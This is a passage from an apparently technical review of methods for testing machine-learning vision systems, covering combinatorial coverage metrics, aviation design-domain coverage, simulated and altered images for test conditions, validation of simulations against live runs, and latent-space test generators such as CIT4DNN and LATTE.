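If the usefulness of coverage depends so much on the factors, perhaps an algorithm can find better ones. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, tested this idea on six public datasets of numbers and categories, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They used metric learning, which transforms the original features so that examples of the same class lie close together and examples of different classes lie far apart. They cut each transformed feature into five bins, trained three types of classifier, and compared set-difference coverage for the test examples that a classifier got right and those it got wrong. A larger difference should make coverage a better warning of error.

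The 18 comparisons covered pairs, triples and four-way combinations on each of six datasets. The best of three metric learning methods beat the original features in 10, tied in 5, and did worse in the 3 on the rice data.

These figures probably overstate how well metric learning works, because they take the best of three methods each time and the methods learned from all the data, including the labels of the test examples. Another problem is that Cody and Freeman counted the training combinations that a group of test examples lacks, and a small group will usually lack more of them than a large one. A good classifier makes few errors, so coverage would differ between its right and wrong answers even if the errors fell at random. This may partly explain why the measure seemed to work better for more accurate classifiers.

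### Covering the design domain of an aviation system

In aviation, coverage is becoming something that a developer must demonstrate. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for test data that cover the whole *operational design domain* of a learned component, its equivalent of the operational space, but doesn't specify how to show this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure:

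1. Group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, where this hides no difference that matters for safety.
2. Work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. Use these dependencies to remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety.
4. Cut each remaining parameter into bins, with finer bins where the parameter matters more.
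5. List every combination of bins that has no test scenario, create scenarios for them, and repeat until none is left.

Requiring every cell to be covered is a much stricter standard than pair coverage. The researchers tried it on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by changing their vertical speed. Its five inputs are relative altitude (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the time until they are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 values), which combine into 55,296,000 cells.

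They first collapsed the previous advice and the intruder's vertical speed to one bin each, which left 192,000 cells. Then they applied the physics. Two aircraft far apart in altitude can't collide if little time remains. With the intruder in level flight, a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute and a near miss defined as 100 feet, the largest altitude difference that still matters *τ* seconds before the closest approach is

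*h*ₘₐₓ(*τ*) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3*τ*) feet

They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells, 60 percent fewer. An existing database of 1.97 million rows, not designed for coverage, filled only 2,001 of them, or 2.6 percent.

The list of 74,415 empty cells is the useful result because each cell can become a new scenario. The claim that the reduction keeps every combination relevant to safety is doubtful. Most of the reduction came from collapsing two inputs, and the test can't reveal a fault that occurs only after a particular piece of earlier advice. Removing diverging encounters is also risky. If an aircraft is below the intruder and descending, the only danger is that the system wrongly tells the pilot to climb, and a test should look for that kind of error.

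### What full coverage leaves open

Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a cell counts as covered after a single scenario, whether or not the system behaved correctly, and they call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. For most learned systems, whether coverage is even necessary depends on choices the tester makes.

One such choice is how to divide continuous values into bins. Suppose eight factors have three bins each, and 15 images cover all 252 pairs of bins from different factors. If the tester splits every bin in half, there are 28 × 36 = 1,008 pairs, and the same 15 images can contain at most 420 of them. Coverage falls from 100 percent to at most 42 percent.

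The definition of a factor matters as much. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, points out that testers can treat each combination of alteration type and strength as a level of one factor, or treat type and strength as separate factors. If images and questions each have four types of alteration and three strengths, a tester needs 12 × 12 = 144 tests to report complete pair coverage under the first definition and only 16 under the second.

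Like inclusion/exclusion experiments, coverage takes in only the factors that somebody recorded.

Ordinary coverage also doesn't count how often each combination appears. In conventional software, a combination that triggers a fault usually does so every time, so one test is enough. A model learns from repeated examples, so one training image of a white vehicle in snow may teach it nothing. One test image can also miss a failure that affects only some of the scenes in a cell, as with the pylon's shadow.

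Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) responded by counting how often each combination appears in the training data and measuring how uneven the counts are. Their pilot study, on one public dataset with several classical learning algorithms, showed that unevenness could raise or lower performance. Standard measures of feature importance didn't predict which would happen, and adding data didn't always help. So testers can now measure the imbalance but can't yet tell from the measurement whether to correct it.

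The most serious limit is that full coverage does not bound the failure rate. The 15 runs that cover every pair of eight three-level factors contain at most 15 × 56 = 840 of the 1,512 triples. Suppose the system fails exactly when three particular conditions coincide, and that triple is one of those missing. The test will then cover every pair and find no failures. If each of the three conditions independently holds 80 percent of the time in the field, the system will fail on 0.8³, or about half, of its inputs.

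A poster from NIST and the Austrian institute SBA Research, *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, presents coverage as a guide to the risk that remains after testing. This has some basis for conventional software, because surveys of past faults indicate how many conditions usually combine to cause a failure. Applying the argument to learned systems would require a similar survey of their failures, and *TestifAI* (2026) describes the importance of low-order interactions as an assumption of its method. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) objects more broadly that coverage criteria do not account for the statistical nature of what a model learns, and proposes describing the design domain with probabilities instead.

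### Covering outputs instead of inputs

Testers can also cover combinations of the model's outputs instead of its inputs. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Testing Focuses on Outcomes, Not Inputs* describes one such method, reverse n-wise output testing. Testers sort the outputs into meaningful classes, such as levels of confidence, and build a covering array over those classes. They then need inputs that produce each combination. For a vehicle detector, the output factors might be the label, the confidence and the size of the box drawn around the vehicle. One required pair would be "truck" with low confidence.

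This could expose behavior that a dataset with high input coverage never triggers, but it can fail to reveal missed targets. When the detector misses a truck in a pylon's shadow, its output may be a high-confidence "no vehicle", the same output it correctly gives for thousands of empty fields. The combination is already covered, so testers have no reason to look further. To catch such errors, they would have to include the correct answer as another factor, and then they are searching for errors directly.

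*M$^3$-Test* evaluates its test suites by the errors they find. The study runs a complete library of altered images and questions, records every request that an alteration breaks, and then checks how many of those failures a smaller suite would have found. This directly shows how well a covering array finds failures, but it requires running the whole library first, which is feasible with stored images and a computer but not with aircraft.

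## Can simulated scenes and altered images supply the missing test conditions?

A coverage count gives testers a list of combinations that their data lack, such as a tank with open hatches seen from a shallow angle. On a live range they may have no way to work through that list. They can't order fog, and they can't photograph the same truck in the same pose under four different skies. With a computer, they can render the missing scene in a 3D engine, or take a real photograph and alter it as haze, vibration or a poorer camera would have. (They can also steer an image generator through its latent variables, which raises separate problems.)

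### Rendering a factorial design

In a game engine, a tester can set every factor directly. *PUG* (2023), a family of test sets from Meta's AI laboratory, uses the Unreal Engine to render 3D objects with a chosen background, size, texture and camera angle. One image takes about a second on one graphics processor, which is fast enough to make even a very large full factorial practical. PUG: Animals combines 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, which makes 215,040 cells with one image each. Rendering them took about an hour on 64 processors.

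Every animal appears on every background, so the design avoids the confounding in MSTAR, where each vehicle had its own patch of ground. If a network recognizes the elephant on a road but not in a museum, the background caused the failure. A network trained on 50 of the backgrounds scored 80 percent on the other 14, compared with more than 99 percent on its training images. Oddly, accuracy on the remaining combinations fell when the training set also showed some of the animals on every background. The same thing happened with Shaya's radar networks when their training images included only some vehicle types at the test angle.

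PUG: ImageNet is meant for testing existing models. It shows 724 objects and changes one factor at a time. These are percentages of correct answers, with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs for comparison:

| Model | Photographs | Camera turned sideways | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
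| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

CLIP does worse than ViT-Base on photographs but better in every rendered column, so a ranking on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to robustness here. The sizes of the drops are harder to interpret, because ResNet-50's fall from 81.5 to 38.1 percent combines the effect of changing the camera angle with the effect of switching from photographs to rendered objects. Only the camera angle would matter in the field.

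Because the set changes one factor at a time, it also can't reveal interactions. Rendering every combination of the six factors would take 6.6 billion images and more than three years on the same 64 processors. But a half fraction with two levels per factor would need only 32 images per object, or 23,168 in total, compared with 88,328 in the set. It would separate all the main effects and two-factor interactions but omit the intermediate levels.

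### Altering real photographs

A model may fail to recognize a rendered truck as a truck. Testers can avoid that problem by starting from a real photograph and changing only how the camera would have recorded it. The software company Kitware develops a tool for this, the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), and contributes it to a Pentagon program for AI testing tools, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* describes alterations at three stages: the scene before light reaches the camera, the sensor itself, and later processing such as compression. NRTK uses pyBSM, an open-source library, to model how light travels through the air and how a sensor records it. Testers can set the sensor's pixel spacing, the amount of vibration, the focus or the strength of atmospheric turbulence.

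Haze shows the principle. The usual model mixes each pixel's color *I* with the color of the sky, *S*:

*I*′ = *I* e^(−β*d*) + *S* (1 − e^(−β*d*))

Here *d* is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and β is the density of the haze. As β increases, distant objects fade into the sky first.

Testers could apply a factorial design to such controls by setting haze, vibration, range and resolution at two levels each and making all 16 versions of every photograph. They would estimate the effect of haze within each photograph, then average over all photographs. Because each estimate compares versions of the same scene, differences between scenes cancel out. With 200 photographs, the model processes 3,200 images, but the sample size for predicting the effect of haze on new scenes is still 200.

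Altering photographs has limits that rendering doesn't. Testers can degrade a close photograph until it resembles a distant one, but they can't do the reverse or change which way the truck faces. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* also warns that effects applied one after another, such as sensor noise and atmospheric blur, may not match effects that occur together in a real camera. A factorial analysis could then report an interaction that comes from the order in which the effects were applied.

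*How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, by Kitware engineers RichardWebster and Veenhuis, describes experiments that vary one factor at a time. They took one drone photograph, in which a detector found 23 people and vehicles, and applied 30 levels of haze. Average precision, a score that combines correct labels with correct positions, fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. Small objects disappeared first. In a second series, with up to 275 water droplets on the lens, the score fell more erratically because the effect depended on where the droplets landed.

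This is a demonstration, and its presenters recommend many more images for a real test, where two other details would also matter. The score compares the detector with its own output on the clear photograph, so an object it missed there never counts as an error. The tutorial also attributes the early disappearance of objects near the horizon to denser fog there, but the published code supplies no map of distances, and without one the tool treats everything in the scene as being at the same distance. The small size of distant objects is the likelier explanation.

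Pilots also can't use the tutorial's draft conclusion, that operations above a haze factor of 1.5 need mitigation, until someone converts the factor into visibility in meters. NRTK's status page, last updated in February 2026, lists the algorithms' correctness as verified and their operational realism as "in progress". It describes the results as "indicative rather than authoritative" and unsuitable for precise predictions of field performance.

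### A gap in the average or a gap in the effects

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines the *reality gap* as the difference between something obtained from a simulation and its real-world counterpart. The gap can cause false confidence, when the simulation is easier than reality, or false alarms, when the system fails only in the simulation.

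Most published figures show the difference in average performance between synthetic and real images. In *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026), a detector found 98.5 percent of the objects in synthetic images and 75.5 percent in real ones. The two best detectors in *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) both scored 99.3 on synthetic test images but 95.1 and 92.5 on real ones, so the synthetic tests did not show which was better. All of these detectors had trained on synthetic images, which gave them an advantage on the synthetic tests. A military detector trained on real images might do better on real images than on synthetic ones.

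A simulation can be wrong about average performance and still be useful in a designed experiment. If it raises scores by ten points in every condition, the differences between conditions are still right. The danger is a simulation that matches the real average but misstates those differences. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of real vehicles in clear air and 60 percent in fog, while the simulation gives 75 percent for both. The simulation misses the effect of fog even though the averages agree.

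A validation test should therefore run the same cells live and in simulation and fit one model to both sets of results. Let *z* be 0 for a live run and 1 for a simulated one:

*y* = β₀ + Σ βᵢ*x*ᵢ + γ*z* + Σ δᵢ*x*ᵢ*z* + ε

The coefficient γ is the difference between the average simulated and live results. With factors coded as −1 and +1, 2δᵢ is the difference between the simulated and live effects of factor *i*. Simulation can replace live tests of a factor only if that difference is small. Interactions between factors need the same check, which requires adding terms to the model.

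The number of live runs limits how well testers can establish this. Take the earlier example of miss distance with a scatter of 10 m, and compare 32 live runs with 3,200 simulated ones. The standard error of the difference in effects is

√(4 × 10²/32 + 4 × 10²/3,200) ≈ 3.55 m

Nearly all of the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the live runs, so more simulation would hardly reduce it. The test has a power of about 0.8 to detect a disagreement of 10 m, but only 0.29 to detect one of 5 m. To show agreement, the whole confidence interval should lie within a limit set in advance, because failing to detect a disagreement is not evidence of agreement. Here even a 90 percent interval extends 5.8 m to either side of the estimate, so no result could show agreement to within 5 m.

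### What matched comparisons have found

Researchers at the Dutch defense institute TNO came close to this design in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024). They filmed an intersection in Eindhoven in dry and rainy weather, by day and by night, and rebuilt it in the Unity game engine from aerial images and public building models. Each of the four combinations had 60 annotated real frames and 1,000 simulated ones. They ran a large and a small version of the same detector, expecting bad conditions to reduce the small one's performance more and so give a clearer pattern to compare.

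They concluded that simulation can approximate real performance but that it is hard to judge whether a given simulation represents reality. Their real data illustrate the problem, because the 60 frames in each cell came from a single 15-minute video and the two daylight videos were recorded seven hours apart. If the effect of rain differs between the real and simulated frames, the simulated rain may be wrong, or the traffic and light may have changed between the recordings. Recording on several rainy days would have helped more than adding frames.

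Fokkinga and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison of SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, with real recordings. Accuracy declined similarly in both as conditions worsened. But detectors did best under overcast skies in the real recordings and in clear weather in the simulated ones, so a crew that relied on the simulation would choose the wrong weather.

Altered photographs have had a larger trial. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested a large collection of models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's score on artificially altered photographs with its score on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. The correlations across models were:

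| Artificial alteration | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They go too far in inferring from the average that "we do not need to go into the wild" for such images. These correlations show whether models that do well on altered images also do well in real weather, which is useful for choosing among candidates, but not whether artificial snow reduces a particular model's accuracy as much as real snow does. A program about to field one detector needs to know that. Artificial frost also predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, which suggests that part of the correlation may just reflect some models being better at everything.

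Even with real water, the actual level of a factor can differ from its nominal setting. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at a German outdoor rain facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. Testers who relied on the settings would divide the loss of performance across that range by 40 instead of 22.5, and so underestimate the effect of each millimeter per hour by 44 percent. Xia and colleagues propose measuring the size and speed of the drops along the sensor's path, and comparing the response of a lidar (a laser scanner) in simulated rain with its response in natural rain.

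Mundane differences can also matter most in purely digital scenes. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) traced the poor performance of a roadside lidar detector trained on a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of a real site, to four causes that better-looking graphics would not have fixed. The twins had no walking pedestrians, their frames held about 220,000 points, compared with 50,000 in the test frames, their objects were too small and sparse, and one twin was offset from the real sensor's coordinates.

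Newer tools make matched cells easier to produce. *DrivIng* (2026) provides a digital twin of an 18 km route, in which recorded traffic can be replayed at the same coordinates with substitute vehicle models. *Cam2Sim* (2026) uses Gaussian splatting, which fits millions of small colored blobs to camera images until they reproduce the scene. Its preliminary validation tests one steering network on a real drive, in a conventional simulation of the same street, and in a version with the reconstructed imagery. This comparison can separate errors in the simulated street's layout from errors in its appearance. To validate factor effects, testers would have to repeat it in other light and weather, with real drives in each condition.

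The field has done little of this. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) find far less research on using synthetic images for testing than for training. Of the 235 driving studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported more than one family of measures, such as sensor data together with driving behavior. Even those did not necessarily show which discrepancies would change a test's verdict.

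### What official guidance requires

Pentagon policy requires *verification*, *validation* and *accreditation* before a simulation's results count. Verification checks that the software implements the intended model, validation checks that the model represents the real world accurately enough, and accreditation is the official decision to accept the simulation for a specific purpose. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), signed by both the developmental and the operational test offices, states that accreditation never covers every use of a simulation. A simulation accredited for one operational test needs a new accreditation for the next, though earlier work can shorten the process. For operational tests, the service's test agency makes the decision, and the program's test plan must identify the source of the validation data.

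The guidebook recommends much the same matched design as above. Testers choose responses that both the simulation and the live test can produce, list the factors, and set *acceptability criteria*, the largest differences they will tolerate. They then plan live runs that match simulated ones as far as feasible. One stated aim is to check that the effects of factors are accurate, as well as that results look realistic. A metamodel fitted to the simulated results can help testers choose the conditions for the live runs. The guidebook also distinguishes statistical from practical significance, since a very large simulated sample can make a trivial difference look significant. It treats a hypothesis test only as an aid to the decision.

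In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, synthetic and real scores differed by 4.2 points for one detector and 6.8 for the other. The gap may therefore depend on the model as well as the images, so testers who have validated a simulation with one version of a detector should check it again after retraining.

The other difficulty is that some cells have no live data at all, and these are the main reason for wanting a simulation. For these cells, the guidebook has experts judge whether an extrapolation is credible and document their reasons. The experts have no theory of how a detector will respond to a tank with its hatches open, so their judgment deserves less trust here than it would for a missile's flight.

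## Can the latent space of a generative model supply test factors?

Test planners who use a game engine still have to list the factors themselves. Some researchers hope to get the list from a generative model instead. Such a model learns how the images in a large collection differ and encodes the differences in a small set of latent variables, whose possible values make up its *latent space*. If testers could use these variables as factors, they would rely less on guesses about which conditions matter. The rotated-digit study gives this idea some support, because coverage tracked accuracy there only when one of the factors came from an autoencoder.

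### From a short vector to an image

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compare the three main kinds of generator. A *variational autoencoder* has an encoder, which reduces an image *x* to a vector of latent variables *z*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + β × KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *N*(0, *I*))

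Here *q*(*z* | *x*) is the distribution of latent values that the encoder assigns to the image, and KL measures how far that distribution is from independent standard normal distributions. The weight β is normally 1. The second term lets testers draw a random vector from the normal distribution and expect the decoder to turn it into a plausible image.

In a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, one network makes images from random vectors while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training each network pushes the other to improve. The images are often sharper, but the generator may learn only part of the variety in the data. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a text prompt such as "a truck on a snowy road".

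*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) gives an example of the kind of latent variables testers would like to find. It uses dSprites, a collection of black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each with one simple shape. An autoencoder reduced the 4,096 pixels to six latent variables. Changing these one at a time showed that five of them seemed to control horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, while the sixth had no effect. But dSprites, unlike photographs of a battlefield, was generated from exactly five independent features.

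The 2023 method measures the coverage of an existing test set. It discards images that don't resemble the training data, encodes the rest, divides the range of each latent variable into intervals, and counts which combinations of intervals appear.

### CIT4DNN, step by step

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, use the same idea to generate tests. For MNIST, the handwritten digits, their procedure is as follows:

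1. Train a variational autoencoder on the images and keep the nine latent variables that carry information.
2. Cut each variable into 20 intervals of equal probability. The intervals near zero are narrow and the outer ones are wide.
3. Choose a region of the latent space. The length of a random latent vector follows a known distribution, so testers can convert a probability into a minimum and maximum length. The ordinary region contains the middle 99 percent of vectors. The rarest region contains about one vector in 10,000, all unusually long or unusually short.
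4. Build a covering array of strength 3 over the intervals, leaving out combinations that lie outside the region.
5. Pick a point in the cell that each row describes. If the point falls outside the region, a constraint solver finds another point in the same cell that lies inside.
6. Decode the points into images and give them to two classifiers trained on the same data. Count a fault whenever the two disagree.

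Nine variables form 84 sets of three, and each set has 20³ = 8,000 combinations of intervals, for a total of 672,000 combinations. A full factorial would have 20⁹ cells, or 512 billion. CIT4DNN covered every feasible combination in the ordinary region with about 14,600 images. Generation took 15 seconds for that region and 74 seconds for the rarest region. An hour of random sampling produced 1.5 billion vectors but missed 12 percent of the combinations in the rarest region.

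The next table gives the share of generated images on which the two networks disagreed. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains pictures of house numbers. The last two datasets test networks that estimate an aircraft's heading on a runway and steer a simulated car. The last column follows from the networks' published accuracy. Two classifiers can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate on real test images cannot exceed the sum of their error rates.

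| Dataset | Ordinary region | Rarest region | Most possible on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 24.4% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| SVHN | 18.6% | 24.6% | 8.3% |
| TaxiNet (runway) | 12.9% | 17.0% | – |
| Udacity (steering) | 6.0% | 6.0% | – |

Dola and colleagues conclude that faults become more common as inputs become rarer. The increase is large for MNIST, small for FashionMNIST and absent for the steering networks. The last column raises a bigger concern, because even in the ordinary region the classifiers disagreed at about twice the maximum possible rate for real test images. Either the generated images are harder than real ones, or many don't clearly show any one digit or garment. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody labeled the images.

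Disagreement also can't reveal an error that both networks make. If neither was trained on images of a truck in a pylon's shadow, both may output "no vehicle", and the test will count the image as a success.

With 14,600 images, analysts could fit a logistic regression with the nine latent variables as factors. CIT4DNN doesn't do this, and *TestifAI* criticizes combinatorial methods of this kind for pursuing diversity and coverage without modeling how interactions affect behavior. The regression might show that the fourth latent variable doubles the odds of a fault, but a crew couldn't use that result until somebody worked out what the variable does to the image.

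### Searching between classes

CIT4DNN spreads its images over the whole region, whether or not the classifier has trouble there. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that rare inputs may not expose a model's weaknesses. SINVAD, an older generator, searches for weaknesses by changing one latent variable at a time, guided by the classifier's output, but it is slow. It found 842 disagreements on MNIST in five hours. CIT4DNN found 671 in one pass and a total of 1,339 after a second, and generating the images for both passes took 50 seconds.

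LATTE, which Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) describe in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, searches between classes instead. It starts from a real image, the seed, and picks an image of a different class, the anchor. It encodes both and moves part of the way from one to the other:

*z* = *z*(seed) + (*E* / 10) × (*z*(anchor) − *z*(seed))

The default is *E* = 3, so the new point lies three-tenths of the way to the other class. LATTE then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned list of codes, which keeps it close to familiar images, and decodes it. Each method generated 10,000 images per dataset, and these are the numbers on which two classifiers disagreed:

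| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| FashionMNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

A method that searches for the boundary between classes should find more disagreements than one that doesn't, but it is less clear that these disagreements are errors. A picture partway between an 8 and a 9 may have no right answer, and Duan and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not as a definite mistake. They used DINOv2, an image model, to measure how far each image had drifted from its seed. At the default setting, the drift was lower than for the other methods they compared. But both the drift and the number of failures rise with *E*, so the failure count depends partly on a setting the tester chooses and can't be used to estimate how often the classifier fails.

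### Directions for position, lighting and failure

A single latent variable may mean nothing while a particular mixture of them means a great deal. Moving along such a mixture, called a *direction*, could change one property of the image. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, look for directions by starting from a change they can make themselves. They take a generated image, shift it sideways by a few pixels, and search for the latent vector that reproduces the shifted image. Repeating this for many images gives a set of paths through the latent space, to which they fit one direction *u* of length 1. To set the property to level *t*, they replace the vector *z* with

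*z* − (*z* · *u*)*u* + *tu*

which changes the component along *u* and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. This is close to what a test planner means by setting a factor to a level. In BigGAN, a generator of ordinary photographs with 128 latent numbers, the method controlled an object's position and size fairly precisely. A direction fitted on ten kinds of object also worked for ten others.

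Lighting is harder to change by moving pixels around. In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) use existing image classifiers to find a direction in latent space that controls it. A classifier scores thousands of generated rooms for "indoor lighting", and the researchers find the boundary in latent space between high-scoring and low-scoring rooms. The direction at right angles to this boundary should switch the lights on. They then move new vectors along it and check that the score rises. In the generators they studied, the early layers mostly set the layout of a scene, the middle layers its objects, and the later layers its lighting and colors.

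A tester may not know which property to look for. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, rank latent dimensions by how strongly each lowers a classifier's score for the correct answer. They trained the generator on images of digits, half of them blurred and noisy. They then interpreted the ten most influential dimensions by looking at the pictures: three added noise, three distorted the shape, three hid part of the digit, and one made it fainter.

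This list of possible causes is useful, and blur filters alone would not have produced the distorted shapes. However, the method requires access to the classifier's internal weights, and the researchers tried it only on generated images. Some of the failures were also false, because when the researchers altered an average 3 until the classifier changed its answer, several of the resulting images had become an 8, a 1 or a 5.

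### Varying one thing at a time

A latent variable or direction can serve as a test factor, as altitude does, only if it means the same thing in every image and testers can change it while holding everything else constant. The image must also still match its label after the change, and the generator must be able to produce the conditions found in the field.

The size and position directions come close to having a stable meaning, but the raw latent variables in CIT4DNN were not intended to have one. CIT4DNN's covering array depends only on the number of latent variables, so testers could use the same array for digits and for runways, and they can shuffle its columns to get more images. Reusing the array saves computing time, but it is possible only because the design uses no information about the task.

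There is also a mathematical obstacle to learning such factors from images alone. Suppose a decoder uses *z*₁ for the sun's elevation and *z*₂ for range, both independent and standard normal. Define

*a* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) / √2 and *b* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / √2

These are also independent and standard normal. A second decoder could take *a* and *b* as its inputs, recover *z*₁ and *z*₂ from them, and then work exactly like the first. In this second decoder, increasing *a* raises the sun and lengthens the range together. The two decoders produce the same images equally often, so no collection of unlabeled images can show which has the "right" variables. Locatello and colleagues proved more generally in 2019 that any set of independent latent variables has infinitely many equivalent sets in which every variable is a mixture of the original ones. Learning separate factors without labels, known as unsupervised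 disentanglement, is therefore impossible unless the method adds assumptions about the model or the data.

This would spoil a designed experiment in a way that is easy to miss. If a tester runs a full factorial in *a* and *b*, with each set to −1 and +1, the four runs have these values of the real factors:

| *a* | *b* | Sun's elevation, *z*₁ | Range, *z*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 0 |
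| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

No run combines a high sun with a long range. The balanced factorial changes only one real factor at a time, so it can't reveal how the two interact. The interaction that the analyst calculates for *a* and *b* instead measures the difference between the curvatures of the two real effects.

Glushkovsky (2021), in *Designing Complex Experiments by Applying Unsupervised Machine Learning*, ran into a similar problem when trying to shorten test plans. An autoencoder placed the 16 runs of a four-factor design on a two-dimensional map, and Glushkovsky decoded regular grids of seven and nine points into new runs. The grids were symmetrical, but the factors in the resulting plans were neither balanced nor independent of each other. The classical half fraction, which needs eight runs, has balanced and independent factors. The map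 also changed each time the autoencoder was retrained. If testers used latent variables as factors, retraining the generator could change what the factors mean.

Assumptions do help. Plumerault and colleagues trained autoencoders on dSprites with β set to 1, 5, 10 and 20, and control of the shape's position became more precise as β rose. A high β favors independent latent variables. But Dola and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that complete independence is rarely achievable, and in real scenes it may not even be desirable. In BigGAN, the direction for vertical position seemed to involve the background, probably because of the horizon. On flat ground, a truck higher in the frame is usually farther away.

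### When the label no longer fits

Testers need to know the correct label for an input to score a classifier's answer. Most generators start from an image with a known label, change it slightly, and assume that the label still holds. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) checked this assumption for five generators and three classification tasks, using 220 human assessors. The paper calls an input *valid* if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A picture of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still label it as an animal.

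Automated validators accepted 84 percent of the generated inputs as valid test cases, across five generators, only two of which use a generative model. The validators agreed with people 78 percent of the time and were less reliable on detailed images. A valid image may also have the wrong label. For example, if altering a 9 turns it into a clear 4, the image is valid, but the test counts the correct answer "4" as an error.

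Newer generators do better on difficult images. In a study with 364 human assessors, Maryam and colleagues found that simple autoencoders were good enough for digits, but that diffusion models produced up to 80 percent more valid, label-preserving tests on more complex photographs. The 80 percent figure is a relative gain, so some of the images still fail.

Even a small share of wrong labels matters when the classifier is good. Suppose it makes errors on 2 percent of properly labeled images, and 5 percent of the generated images have changed class without anyone noticing. If the classifier recognizes the new class nearly every time, the measured error rate is about

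0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 ≈ 0.069

and more than two-thirds of the apparent errors are the tester's. The damage to a factor's estimated effect can be worse, because labels are more likely to fail at extreme settings. If 1 percent of the images change class at the low level of a factor and 9 percent at the high level, the measured error rates will be about 3 and 11 percent. An analyst would report a strong effect where none exists. More images would only make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

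### Conditions the generator has never seen

A generator learns to imitate its training images. The "rare" region in CIT4DNN contains images that are rare under the autoencoder, such as digits with an extreme combination of slant and thickness, but no new kinds of object or weather. Plumerault and colleagues likewise do not expect a model to produce an object in a place where the training images never had one. Yang and colleagues note that "indoor lighting" never occurs in scenes of bridges and towers, so it isn't a useful factor for a generator trained on bridges.

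Many conditions that matter in combat are rare in peacetime collections. Suppose one field image in 10,000 shows a vehicle under a certain kind of camouflage net, and a program has 5,000 training images that are a fair sample of the field. The probability that none of them shows the net is

0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If the net does appear once, learning to generate it would still do little to reduce the training loss, which is averaged over all the images. An enemy may also introduce a net or a decoy after the collection ends, so the data cannot contain it. When the classifier and the generator are trained on the same images, as they were in CIT4DNN, both miss the same conditions, and the test is least able to cover the conditions in which the classifier is likely to perform worst.

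Moving further from the center of the latent space won't solve the problem. Dola and colleagues expect that images too far out will stop resembling the training images. Automated validation won't help either, since it typically rejects images that an autoencoder trained on the same data can't reconstruct well, and it could therefore reject a realistic picture of an unfamiliar net. Riccio and Tonella found that the validators had trouble even with simple images that people considered valid but that differed from the original dataset.

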